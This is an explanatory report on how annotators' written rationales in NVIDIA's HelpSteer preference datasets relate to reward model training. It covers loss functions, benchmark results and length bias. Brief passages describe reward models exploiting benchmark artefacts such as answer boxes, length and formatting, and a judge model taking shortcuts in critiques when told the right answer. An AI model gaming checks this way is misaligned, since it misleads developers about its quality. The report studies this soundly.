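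The best-known evidence of harm from writing down reasons is a jam experiment that the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler published in 1991. Students tasted and rated five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. When students did only this, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' rankings. The average was 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler argued that people who analyse their reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words, and then adjust their preferences to match.

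Many qualities of a chat response are easier to put into words than the taste of jam. Annotators can easily explain a wrong date or a missing step, so writing about it should do little harm to the rating. Like the taste of jam, whether a story is funny or moving is harder to explain, and having to do so might push annotators towards faults they can name, such as length or formatting. HelpSteer's annotators rate before they write, which may protect the rating, although they know from the start that they will have to justify it.

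### When a chatbot writes the reasons

Annotators may use a language model to write some rationales. In a small study from 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and the style of the text that 33% to 46% had used a language model. Explaining a preference is a similar task, since it also means writing a short text about a longer one, and annotators paid by the item earn more if they work faster.

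NVIDIA banned its annotators from using language models, and its contractors took steps to enforce the ban, but that doesn't show how many complied. The 2023 estimate doesn't show this either, because it covered anonymous workers on an open marketplace, while NVIDIA's annotators were specialists who had passed a selection process.

HelpSteer3's writing rules may have made cheating harder to detect. Besides the set opening, they required complete sentences with no grammar or spelling mistakes, which makes the text look a lot like a chatbot's. By contrast, the misspelt "resourses" in the paella explanation suggests that a person typed it. Wu's experiment disabled copy and paste and rejected answers that were too short or repetitive. These barriers stop the laziest cheating, but a determined worker could still retype a chatbot's answer.

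An annotator could also make a genuine choice between responses and then have a chatbot explain it, in which case the rationale would be only a guess at the annotator's reasons. Just and colleagues produced their rationales this way, and the rationales still improved the chat models they trained. Undisclosed chatbot text may therefore do little harm to a developer who only needs plausible explanations, but it would defeat the purpose of paying annotators to give their own reasons.

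### True motives and true faults

An annotator who writes a rationale makes two claims, and either can be true without the other. They claim that a response has some feature, such as a mistake, and that this feature is why they preferred one response to another.

| Rationale | Did it drive the choice? | Is it true of the response? |
|---|---|---|
| The oxygen list uses capitals | Unknown | Yes |
| The Lucifer response mentions the brightest object in the sky | No, because the response the participant chose doesn't mention it | Yes |
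| A comparison of design programs makes clear that Sketch is for iOS | Possibly | No, the response says macOS |
| The JavaScript program doesn't reverse the words | Unknown | No, it does |

The Lucifer explanation is useless for learning why the annotator made the choice, but it accurately describes something in the response shown. The Sketch explanation, from Community Alignment, describes the response inaccurately, though the annotator may well have valued the point it mentions and remembered it wrongly.

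Which claim matters depends on what a developer wants from the rationale. A developer who wants to learn how much people value brevity compared with accuracy needs their real motives, and the experiments on choice blindness and stockings are a serious problem for that use. Training a model to point out faults mainly requires that the faults be real. An annotator who chose the lower-case oxygen list because it looked tidier, then noticed the false claim about respiration while writing the rationale, has still written something useful for that training.

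Faults are also much easier to check than motives. A second reader can look for the capitals, and anyone can run the JavaScript program. Checking a motive takes an experiment, such as correcting the fault an annotator named and asking new annotators whether they still prefer the other response. If most of them do, the fault was real but probably didn't determine the original choice.

The two claims are related, because people who defend a choice tend to look for evidence that supports it. They have a reason to search the losing response for mistakes and little reason to mention mistakes in the winner. Their justifications could therefore be accurate in every detail and still give a lopsided picture of the responses. HelpSteer3 collects separate feedback on each response, which should reduce this bias because annotators must also assess the winner on its own. But it can't remove the bias,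 because annotators have usually seen both responses by the time they finish writing.

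## Reward models trained on ratings and preferences without the text

NVIDIA's annotators rate every response and choose the better one in every pair, so a developer can train a reward model on these ratings and preferences and ignore the written rationales. Such models take little compute to run and are already quite accurate, so rationales are worth adding to the training data only if they produce a better model.

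### Predicting a rating

Ratings suit a regression model, which learns to predict the score an annotator would give a response. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with 70 billion parameters. They added a small layer that outputs five numbers at the end of a response, one for each rated quality, and trained the model to minimise the squared error:

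$$\text{loss}_{\text{regression}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} (\hat s_k - s_k)^2$$

Here $s_k$ is the annotators' rating for quality $k$, on a scale from 0 to 4, and $\hat s_k$ is the model's prediction. Because the error is squared, a prediction that is 2 points off adds four times as much to the loss as one that is 1 point off.

RLHF needs a single reward for each response, so developers have to combine the five predictions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes using a weighted sum for an early reward model trained on HelpSteer2. Training on the helpfulness rating alone avoids having to choose weights.

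A predicted rating keeps the meaning of the original scale, so a developer can filter example responses by, for example, discarding everything below 3. Bradley-Terry rewards don't allow this because only the difference between two rewards is meaningful. The best Bradley-Terry model in HelpSteer2-Preference gave the responses in one benchmark rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair.

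### Three losses for comparisons

A Bradley-Terry model learns from pairs. Let $\Delta$ be the reward of the response that annotators chose minus the reward of the one they rejected. The formula gives their choice a probability of $\sigma(\Delta)$, and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{regular}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

This loss ignores how strongly annotators preferred the winner. Wang and colleagues therefore tried two others that include the strength $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Researchers at Meta had introduced the first in 2023, and the second was new:

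$$\text{loss}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

$$\text{loss}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin loss rewards a model for matching the gap between two responses' scores to the strength of people's preference. The scaled loss only rewards it for scoring the preferred response higher, but counts a "much better" pair as if it appeared three times in the data. The oxygen lists would therefore count three times and the two answers on renewable energy twice.

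Suppose annotators found one response much better, and the model favours it by 1. The regular loss is 0.31. The margin loss is $-\log\sigma(-2)$, or 2.13, because the gap falls 2 short of the target of 3. The scaled loss is three times the regular loss, or 0.94. The margin loss is also 2.13 when the model wrongly favours the loser of a "slightly better" pair by 1, so the correct prediction gets the same penalty as a wrong one. Wang and colleagues suggest that such high losses could push a model away from correct predictions.

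This explanation is not fully convincing, because training depends on the slope of the loss, which is how quickly the loss falls as the gap widens. The table gives the loss and its slope for four cases.

| Model's prediction | Strength | Margin loss | Slope | Scaled loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right by 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Right by 1 | 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
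| Wrong by 1 | 1 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Wrong by 3 | 3 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 9.15 | 2.86 |

In the worked case, both losses push the model to favour the winner more, and almost equally hard. They differ more in the first and last rows. When the model is badly wrong about a strong preference, the scaled loss pushes nearly three times as hard as the margin loss. The scaled loss barely pushes once the model is right by a wide margin, while the margin loss keeps pushing. The scaled loss therefore concentrates training on serious mistakes. Careless labels may also affect it less, because Wang and colleagues expect annotators to make more errors on slight preferences, which count least.

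### Ratings against comparisons

HelpSteer2-Preference made it possible to compare ratings and preferences on the same prompts and responses. Wang and colleagues tested the resulting models on RewardBench.

| Training data | Loss | RewardBench | Hardest chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five ratings | Regression | 92.4% | 85.5% |
| Helpfulness ratings | Regression | 93.0% | 84.2% |
| Preferences | Regular | 91.5% | 80.3% |
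| Preferences | Margin | 91.5% | 78.5% |
| Preferences | Scaled | 92.7% | 83.5% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences | Regression, then scaled | 93.7% | 85.7% |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | Regression, then scaled | 94.1% | 85.7% |

The original Llama model scored 84.0% as an LLM judge. Reward models trained on either ratings or preferences scored about 8 or 9 points higher, and the choice between the two made little difference once the loss accounted for the strength of preferences.

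Combining ratings and preferences helped a little more. A model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, and further training on preferences with the scaled loss raised its score to 93.7%. When the second stage instead used winners derived from the helpfulness ratings, the score was 92.9%, so the gain seems to come from information in the preferences that the ratings lack. Written justifications would likewise have to improve a model already trained on the ratings and preferences to show that they add information.

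The last step, from 93.7% to 94.1%, used no new data. It used a method called ExPO, which moves the model's weights further in the direction they changed during the second stage. The team tried almost 30 values for how far to move them before choosing a factor of 1.52, so part of this gain may come from fitting the benchmark.

The other scores are probably a little high too, because the researchers tried three learning rates and several saved versions of each model and reported whichever did best on RewardBench. This affects every row, so it matters less when comparing them, but small gaps are still weak evidence. If all 2,985 questions counted equally, a difference of 0.3 points would be about nine answers. The training data is also not perfectly matched, because the regression models, unlike the Bradley-Terry models, could learn from pairs that ended in a tie.

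### Why RewardBench lost its value

By 2025, the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, which left little room to measure progress. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues also point to flaws in the benchmark's questions. In the maths section, the correct solutions put the final answer in a box, while the incorrect ones put it after the words "# Answer". A reward model could get these right by preferring boxes, without following the maths. GPT-4 also labelled many of the hardest chat questions, which favoured models trained on its judgments.

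*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) compared the RewardBench scores of 31 leading open reward models with their results on newer benchmarks. Models that scored above 90% on RewardBench were not consistently better on the newer benchmarks than those that scored around 80%. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

The version of NVIDIA's own reward model that scored 94.1% on RewardBench scored only 70.7% on the newer RM-Bench, and did no better than chance on that benchmark's hard questions.

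### What the newer benchmarks measure

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect a mistake when the style of the responses is misleading. For each chat question, it takes a correct response written by GPT-4o and inserts an error, sometimes by changing a single word. People checked both versions. Each version comes in three styles: concise, verbose, and verbose with formatting such as headings and bold type. *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training generative reward models, describes the resulting three-by-three grid of comparisons for each prompt. The easy comparisons give the longer or more heavily formatted style to the correct response, the hard ones give it to the incorrect response, and the normal ones match the styles.

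JudgeBench contains pairs of responses to difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and only correctness decides which response in a pair is better. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), GPT-4o wrote 350 of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 270.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 questions with new prompts written by people. In most of them, the reward model picks the best of four responses, so guessing would get about 25%. Existing models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. One category covers exact instructions, like the request for lower-case letters in the oxygen example. The older scalar reward models that Liu and colleagues list scored between 37% and 45% in that category.

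Most of these questions have a right answer, whereas NVIDIA asked its annotators which response was more helpful overall. A reward model could therefore get better at predicting annotators' choices without scoring higher on these benchmarks. For example, a model trained only on the Code subset of HelpSteer3-Preference scored just 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions. Wang and colleagues think this is because their annotators also considered comments and coding style, which matter to working programmers but don't affect scores on a benchmark that only checks whether the program works.

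### Results by subset

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained scalar reward models on different parts of the data and, for comparison, on three other datasets. All the models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and used the scaled loss. Two of the comparison datasets, INF-ORM-Preference and Skywork-Preference, combine several earlier datasets, including HelpSteer2.

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
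|---|---|---|
| General, STEM and Code | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| All four subsets | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| General | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| STEM | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Preference | 73.6% | 64.9% |

The researchers emphasise the best result on each benchmark, which is about 5 points above the best result from another dataset and about 10 points above the best previously reported score. When trained on all 40,000 pairs, however, the model beat the one trained on HelpSteer2-Preference by only 1.2 points on RM-Bench and 0.3 on JudgeBench, although the newer dataset is more than four times as large.

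Much of the 10 points also came from a newer base model and a different training run rather than the new annotations. The reward model the team released in 2024 scored 70.7% on RM-Bench. When they retrained on the old data, HelpSteer2-Preference, with the newer Llama model, the score was 77.3%.

The differences on JudgeBench are small in absolute terms. NVIDIA's percentages are consistent with the set of 350 pairs, on which the English subsets lead the Multilingual subset by 15 pairs. Because the set is so small, each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The English subsets probably do have an advantage, but a different set of questions could easily change the order of the models in the middle of the table.

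### Length and formatting

The model trained on the Multilingual subset did best on RM-Bench, even though the benchmark's prompts come from English-language sources, apparently because it relied less on length and formatting. On easy comparisons, where the correct response is the longer or more heavily formatted one, it scored 86.5%, compared with 92.1% for the model trained on the English subsets. On hard comparisons, it scored 80.0% and the English model scored 71.1%.

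Wang and colleagues looked at how often each model chose the correct response when only the styles changed.

| Correct response | Incorrect response | English model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Concise | Verbose | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Concise | Verbose with formatting | 54.9% | 76.7% |
| Verbose | Verbose | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Verbose | Verbose with formatting | 75.8% | 79.8% |

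With concise responses on both sides, the two models are equally good at spotting the error. When the incorrect response is longer, the English model's success rate drops by almost 25 points and the multilingual model's by about 6. (The three rows where the incorrect response has the advantage average 63.5% for the English model, below its hard score of 71.1%, so the two analyses probably weight the questions differently.)

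The English model most likely learned this from its training data. In every subset, the responses annotators preferred were longer on average than the ones they rejected, and models trained on subsets with larger length differences tended to be more easily misled by style.

| Subset | Extra length of preferred responses | Extra bold type | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 19.4% | 65% | 94.0% | 52.2% |
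| STEM | 10.6% | 43% | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| General | 8.7% | 52% | 90.4% | 67.5% |
| Multilingual | 3.6% | 77% | 86.5% | 80.0% |

The Code subset has the largest length difference, and its model did best on easy comparisons and worst on hard ones. The Multilingual subset has the smallest length difference, and its model did worst on easy comparisons and best on hard ones. A learned preference for length would produce this pattern, but four subsets are too few to prove that length is the cause, and they also differ in subject, size and contractor.

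Formatting doesn't follow the same pattern. Preferred responses in the Multilingual subset had 77% more bold markers than rejected ones, the largest difference of the four, and more than three times as many headings. Yet the multilingual model was less affected by formatting than the English model. When both responses were verbose and the incorrect one gained formatting, the multilingual model lost 4.0 points and the English model lost 7.5. This suggests that the models didn't simply copy the formatting differences in their training data.

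A preference for length would hurt results less on JudgeBench, because the same model wrote both responses in each pair and they probably differ less in style than the responses in RM-Bench's hard comparisons. The English subsets may then benefit from their larger size, or from annotators with degrees and programming experience. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results from combining all four subsets to the conflict over style.

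The multilingual model's overall lead on RM-Bench also depends heavily on the chat category. It was ahead by 10.8 points on chat and 3.7 on safety, and behind by a little over 2 points on both maths and code. The four categories count equally, so without the chat result the two models would be almost level. Chat accounts for only 129 of the 1,327 prompts, according to the counts in *RM-OPD* and *Diffusion Reward Models*.

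The length effect in HelpSteer3-Preference is stronger than annotators' explanations would suggest. Few justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference mention style, but that count covers tone rather than length. Words related to length are common in HelpSteer3-Preference.

The ratings and preferences used to train a scalar reward model can show that longer responses tended to win, but not why. An annotator may have liked the length itself, wanted the extra information, or put up with the length because the shorter response had a mistake. A written justification could distinguish these cases, so length bias is one of the more promising problems to address with written reasons.

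### Other people's preferences

Reward models also do worse at predicting the choices of people outside the project that supplied their training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one dataset at a time, then tested it on held-out pairs from each of three datasets.

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic's helpfulness data |
|---|---|---|---|
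| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 77.3% | 64.7% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 67.8% | 71.5% | 72.6% |

Each model did best on the dataset it was trained on. The HelpSteer3 model predicted GPT-4's verdicts in UltraFeedback much better than the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers. Noisy labels explain some of this gap, since even the model trained on Anthropic's data reached only 72.6% accuracy on it. The prompts and responses also differ between the datasets. Still, a drop of 18 points from HelpSteer3 to another set of human judgments suggests that a reward model learns not only what makes a response helpful but also one project's guidelines and its annotators' preferences.

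### Small human datasets and very large ones

A small dataset with careful labels beat much larger ones in 2024. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model separately on HelpSteer2, the original HelpSteer, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and Open Assistant, which volunteers wrote and rated. HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 pairs, but the model trained on it scored 88.8% on RewardBench, more than 9.7 points above the others.

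Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, later trained reward models in the same way on almost all the popular open preference datasets and averaged each model's results over seven benchmarks. The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 68.2%, compared with 63.6% for HelpSteer2 and 68.8% for a version of UltraFeedback, which was labelled by GPT-4. Combining all the datasets gave only 68.9%, so adding more data of mixed quality barely helped. HelpSteer3 did slightly better than UltraFeedback at predicting people's choices on the Chatbot Arena website (65.5% against 64.4%), while UltraFeedback did better on tests of correctness. These averages give little reason to think that human labels, on their own, make a better scalar reward model than GPT-4's.

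To get more out of existing data, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million open preference pairs and combined human checks with automatic ones:

1. A language model describes what a good response to each prompt should do and writes a short guideline for judging the pair.
2. People check some of the pairs using these notes, search engines and language models, but make the final decision themselves.
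3. The team trains a reward model, finds the checked pairs it gets wrong, and looks for similar unchecked pairs.
4. Several language models label these new pairs, with human-checked pairs as examples.
5. After eight rounds, reward models and language models sort through the remaining millions of pairs without human help.

This left 26 million pairs. People had fully checked fewer than 500,000 of them, or under 2%, but these checks seem to have been essential. In an early experiment, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checks raised it by 2.3. Over all eight rounds, a version without human guidance levelled off at around 74% to 75%, while the full process reached 83%.

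Part of the improvement came from giving annotators better information. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their checks raised the average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the language model's notes, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and other tools as well. The same people checked all three sets of pairs, which were separate but similar. Written reasons can therefore improve a scalar reward model that isn't trained on them, if annotators see them before deciding. NVIDIA's annotators had only general guidelines and wrote their reasons after deciding.

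The resulting reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored highest among open models on all seven benchmarks when they came out in July 2025. The largest has only 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, HelpSteer2-Preference | 70 billion | 72.2% | 65.8% | 76.7% |
| NVIDIA, HelpSteer3 English subsets | 70 billion | 79.9% | 73.7% | – |
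| NVIDIA, HelpSteer3 Multilingual | 70 billion | 82.4% | 69.4% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 26 million pairs | 8 billion | 92.8% | 80.0% | 84.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, with corrected pairs added | 8 billion | 96.0% | 83.4% | 86.5% |
| Several language models judging together | – | 89.0% | 87.8% | 83.2% |

NVIDIA reported the figures for its HelpSteer3 models. The rest are from Liu and colleagues, who weight JudgeBench's four subjects equally when averaging. NVIDIA's scores would change by less than half a point with equal weighting. The "corrected" pairs are those the process first rejected, then reused with the winner and loser swapped.

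Skywork-Reward-V2 was also far less affected by style. The version trained on 26 million pairs scored 86.5% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, about 6 points above NVIDIA's multilingual model and 15 above its English one. A scalar reward model can evidently overcome most of this bias without training on rationales, if it has enough well-checked pairs. Its score on exact instructions in RewardBench 2 was 66.2%, far above the older scalar models' scores but still its lowest in any category.

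The human-labelled datasets contributed to this success, since the process started from the Skywork-Preference collection, which includes data from HelpSteer2. The checking was also on a larger scale than NVIDIA attempted with HelpSteer3. The first 290,000 or so curated pairs alone are about seven times as many as HelpSteer3-Preference contains, and they were enough to train a model that beat the best earlier open one.

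Scalar models do not lead on every test. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2% at its highest setting, ahead of both Skywork models in the table. Newer systems also let the judge look things up or run programs. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a judge model a library of grading criteria and tools, such as a program that runs code, and the model picks what it needs for each question. They report that it consistently beats ordinary LLM judges. These systems need far more computation per judgment than a scalar reward model, which uses about as much as generating a single token.

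### How developers use the data

Developers usually mix HelpSteer data with other sources. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's account of a family of reasoning models, describes a reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs. Its open sources were HelpSteer2, with about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer3, with about 40,000, so at least 30,000 pairs came from elsewhere.

In ordinary preference data, a strong model's response is usually preferred to a weak model's response to the same prompt, so a reward model can do well by recognising the strong model's style. To counter this, the NVIDIA team made some of the added pairs with the strong model writing the bad response. In one method, they gave the strong model a slightly altered prompt, so that its response was well written but off-topic for the original question, and used the weaker model's response as the good one.

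Researchers also use HelpSteer3 as a standard training set for comparing reward model designs. *AdaJudge* (2026) trains three small reward models on only the dataset's 40,500 pairs, so that any difference in accuracy comes from the architecture, not the data.

By March 2026, NVIDIA had moved away from scalar reward models for some of this work. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) still includes HelpSteer3 in its RLHF data, but the reward model is now a generative model with 235 billion parameters, trained using the HelpSteer3 method. The team also adjusts rewards for length and gives a bonus to concise responses of high enough quality, so length still needs a separate correction even with a reward model that writes explanations.

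## Reward models trained to write or apply the reasons

The most direct way to use written justifications is to train a model to reproduce them. NVIDIA tried this in 2024 with HelpSteer2-Preference, and the resulting model judged responses less accurately than one trained on the verdicts alone.

### Imitating the justifications

Wang and colleagues call this model a Pairwise Justifier. They started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as they did for their scalar reward models. Its input is a prompt, two responses, and the question "Between @Response 1 and @Response 2, which is better?" They used supervised fine-tuning to train it to answer with an annotator's justification.

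The researchers first gave these free-form texts a uniform format by splitting each one into a statement, which names the better response, and an elaboration, which is everything else. They deleted repeated statements and openings such as "Therefore", and put the statement after the elaboration. The model would then give its reasons before its verdict, and a program could read the verdict.

Moving the statement of preference to the end doesn't suit every rationale. In the photosynthesis example from the guidelines, the annotator first names Response 1 as slightly better, then adds that "the style and formatting of the better response is preferred". After the move, readers reach "the better response" before they know which response it is. A model that imitates such text may learn to write reasons that fit either verdict.

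The researchers trained the full version on up to three justifications per pair and showed it each pair in both orders, changing the labels to match. They then removed one component at a time.

| Training text | RewardBench | Hardest chat questions | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original Llama model) | 84.0% | 70.2% | 86.0% |
| Full justifications | 88.1% | 82.2% | 84.9% |
| Only one justification per pair | 86.1% | 71.7% | 87.2% |
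| Each pair in one order only | 86.8% | 76.1% | 86.0% |
| Statements without elaborations | 88.4% | 78.7% | 85.3% |
| Verdict only ("1" or "2") | 90.0% | 80.0% | 90.9% |

Removing the elaborations, which make up more than three-quarters of the text, barely changed the overall score. Removing all the text raised it by 1.9 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can infer why one response is better more effectively on its own than by following people's explanations.

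The scores by category are more favourable to the justifications. Maths and code account for about 1.5 points of the 1.9-point gap, and HelpSteer2 has no coding prompts, so its annotators never explained what makes a program correct. On the hardest chat questions, which Wang and colleagues consider closest to their data, the model trained on full justifications scored 2.2 points higher than the one trained on verdicts. That lead is small, so it is only weak evidence that the text helped.

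The training method may also have hidden some of the text's value. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict every word of a justification, but only a few of the 100 or so words identify the preferred response. Much of the training therefore goes into copying how annotators write, whereas training on the verdict alone goes entirely into choosing the right response.

The best scalar model scored 94.1%, but it also learned from ratings and judged each response separately, so its score is a poor baseline for judging the text. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which learns only which response won, scored 91.5%. The gap between 90.0% and 91.5% is a better estimate of how much a model's score drops when it compares two responses at once. Wang and colleagues think this format is harder because the model has to assess both responses and then weigh the assessments against each other.

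They also warn that the result comes from only about 6,600 general tasks with loosely structured text, and that more data or stricter writing rules could change it. Going from one justification per pair to as many as three raised the score on the hardest chat questions by 10.5 points, which supports their point about more data.

Later work treats imitation as a baseline or a first step. *EnGRICH* compares its method with a model fine-tuned on human critiques from HelpSteer3. *GRAM-R²* (2025) trains a model on about 40,500 rationales to explain labels it is given, then uses that model to write rationales for a million labelled pairs and trains a generative reward model on them. The paper argues that learning to explain a known preference takes much less annotated data than learning the preferences themselves.

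### Critiques without human examples

A generative reward model can also learn to write critiques without seeing any human ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced one such model, DeepSeek-GRM, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. NVIDIA later adapted their method. For each prompt, DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles for a good answer, critiques the responses against them, and scores each response from 1 to 10.

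Training has two stages. In the first, a model writes several judgments of each set of responses. The researchers discard the judgments that pick the wrong winner, drop the questions that the model always gets right, and fine-tune the model on the rest. In the second, reinforcement learning gives the model a reward of 1 if the best response has the highest score and −1 otherwise. This reward depends only on the outcome, so the principles and critiques affect it only through the scores they lead to.

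For some questions in the first stage, the researchers told the model which response was best and asked it to write a judgment that agreed. The model then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning problems. *GRAM-R²* also has a model explain labels it has been given, so its explanations may take similar shortcuts, although it selects among several for each label.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help. Google's Gemma-2-27B got 59.1% of RewardBench's hardest chat questions right without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. It reached 68.0% with principles GPT-4o had written that had led GPT-4o to the right answer. Good principles therefore seem to help a judge, but the researchers used the right answers to select GPT-4o's principles, so some of these may simply have hinted at which response was correct.

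DeepSeek-GRM also starts from Gemma-2-27B, and the researchers trained a Bradley-Terry model from the same starting point on all the data it could use.

| Benchmark | Bradley-Terry | DeepSeek-GRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7% | 86.0% |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| PPE, correctness | 66.7% | 59.8% |
| RMB | 57.9% | 69.0% |
| Average | 68.6% | 69.9% |

The Bradley-Terry model was better at predicting people's preferences and at choosing correct answers, so the generative model's small lead on average depends on which benchmarks the researchers included. However, a generative model can improve by judging the same responses repeatedly, because it writes a different critique each time, while a scalar model would return the same number. Adding up the scores from 32 judgments raised DeepSeek-GRM's average to 71.0%, and using a second model to discard the weaker judgments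 raised it to 72.8%.

### NVIDIA's version

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used a similar method but gave the model fixed guidelines. The model analyses both responses step by step, rates the helpfulness of each from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair from 1 (Response 1 is much better) to 6 (Response 2 is much better). Its reward depends on how far these numbers are from the annotators':

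$$R = -100f - |\hat h_1 - h_1| - |\hat h_2 - h_2| - |\hat r - r|$$

$h_1$ and $h_2$ are the annotators' helpfulness ratings, and $r$ is their ranking. The same symbols with hats are the model's predictions. $f$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise.

Suppose annotators rated the two JavaScript programs 4 and 2 for helpfulness and gave the pair a ranking of 2. A model that predicts 4, 3 and 3 is off by one on two of the numbers and gets a reward of −2. A model that predicts all three correctly gets 0, the maximum, even if its critique repeats one annotator's false claim that the first program doesn't reverse the words, because the reward depends only on the numbers. The model writes its own critiques, and training doesn't use the justifications and feedback that annotators wrote for HelpSteer3. To address this, Wang and colleagues proposed process rewards in 2026 that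 compare the model's critique with a person's.

The table compares scalar and generative models trained on the same parts of the data. The last figure in each group is for the average of 32 judgments.

| Training data | RM-Bench: scalar / generative / 32 judgments | JudgeBench: scalar / generative / 32 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| All four subsets | 78.5% / 82.7% / 84.0% | 68.9% / 75.1% / 78.6% |
| English subsets | 79.9% / 82.8% / 84.1% | 73.7% / 73.4% / 77.1% |
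| Multilingual | 82.4% / 84.2% / 85.5% | 69.4% / 72.3% / 76.3% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% / 81.7% / 83.4% | 68.6% / 72.0% / 75.7% |

The single-judgment scores NVIDIA highlights, 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, come from two different models. With 32 judgments, those models score 85.5% and 78.6% respectively. A single judgment scored higher than the scalar model in seven of the eight comparisons and nearly tied with it in the other.

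Wang and colleagues first tried to build a generative reward model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the base of their scalar models. Trained on all four subsets, it scored only 72.5% on RM-Bench and 53.4% on JudgeBench, well below the scalar model with the same base and data. They then switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a smaller model that NVIDIA had derived from the same Llama model and trained further on reasoning tasks.

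The JudgeBench gap probably overstates how poorly the first attempt performed. A judge that compares two responses gets credit only if it picks the right one in both orders, whereas a scalar model scores each response separately, so order can't affect its verdict. But the 6-point loss on RM-Bench is also substantial. Writing a critique before the verdict made this base model a worse judge, so the critique format can't explain the later gains by itself. NVIDIA does not report results for a scalar model built on the reasoning model, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the new base.

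The pattern of gains also points to reasoning ability. With all four subsets, the generative model scored 8.7 points higher than the scalar model on RM-Bench's maths questions and 8.9 points higher on code, but only 0.1 points higher on chat and slightly lower on safety. Working through a problem step by step helps to find a wrong sum or a bug, but it did not help this model judge ordinary conversation, which makes up most of HelpSteer3's prompts.

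Generative models also need far more computation. Training on all four subsets took 3,264 node-hours (hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips), compared with 30 for the scalar model. Each judgment takes more than 100 times as much computation, and averaging 32 judgments multiplies that by 32. Wang and colleagues consider this impractical for uses such as RLHF, where a reward model must score many responses, but think it could suit small evaluations.

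### Turning feedback into yes-or-no questions

NVIDIA used HelpSteer3's human-written feedback in *RLBFF*, short for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, September 2025). The paper turned the feedback into short principles and trained reward models to decide whether a response satisfies them. Each principle has a yes-or-no answer because people often disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 on a rating scale, and agreeing would be even harder for something as narrow as conciseness.

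In the paper's example, an annotator describes a corrected program as mostly helpful. The annotator praises it for resolving the issue and including the full code, but would have liked a comment on line 5, where "<=" has become "<". The conversion works as follows:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, reads the feedback and lists the principles behind it. One is "includes inline comments".
2. For each principle, the model quotes the supporting passage, here the remark about line 5, and decides whether the response satisfies the principle. In this case the answer is no.
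3. Software checks that the quoted passage really comes from the feedback.
4. If the principle survives the remaining filters, it becomes a training example. The reward model sees the conversation, the program and the principle, and has to answer "No".

The researchers added the quotations because DeepSeek-V3 often invented principles without them. Checking the quotations removed 2.2% of principles. Another 13.8% were removed because the response only partially satisfied them and it was unclear from the text to what extent.

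They also removed every principle about general helpfulness, roughly 4.5% of the total. These principles came from the fixed opening of each text, so removing them makes the reward model less likely to learn from a restated label instead of the reasons.

The strictest filter kept a principle only if every other annotator had expressed a similar one about the same response. The researchers measured similarity with embeddings, so "accuracy" could match "correctness". The filter reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, and merging those with the same meaning left 33,000.

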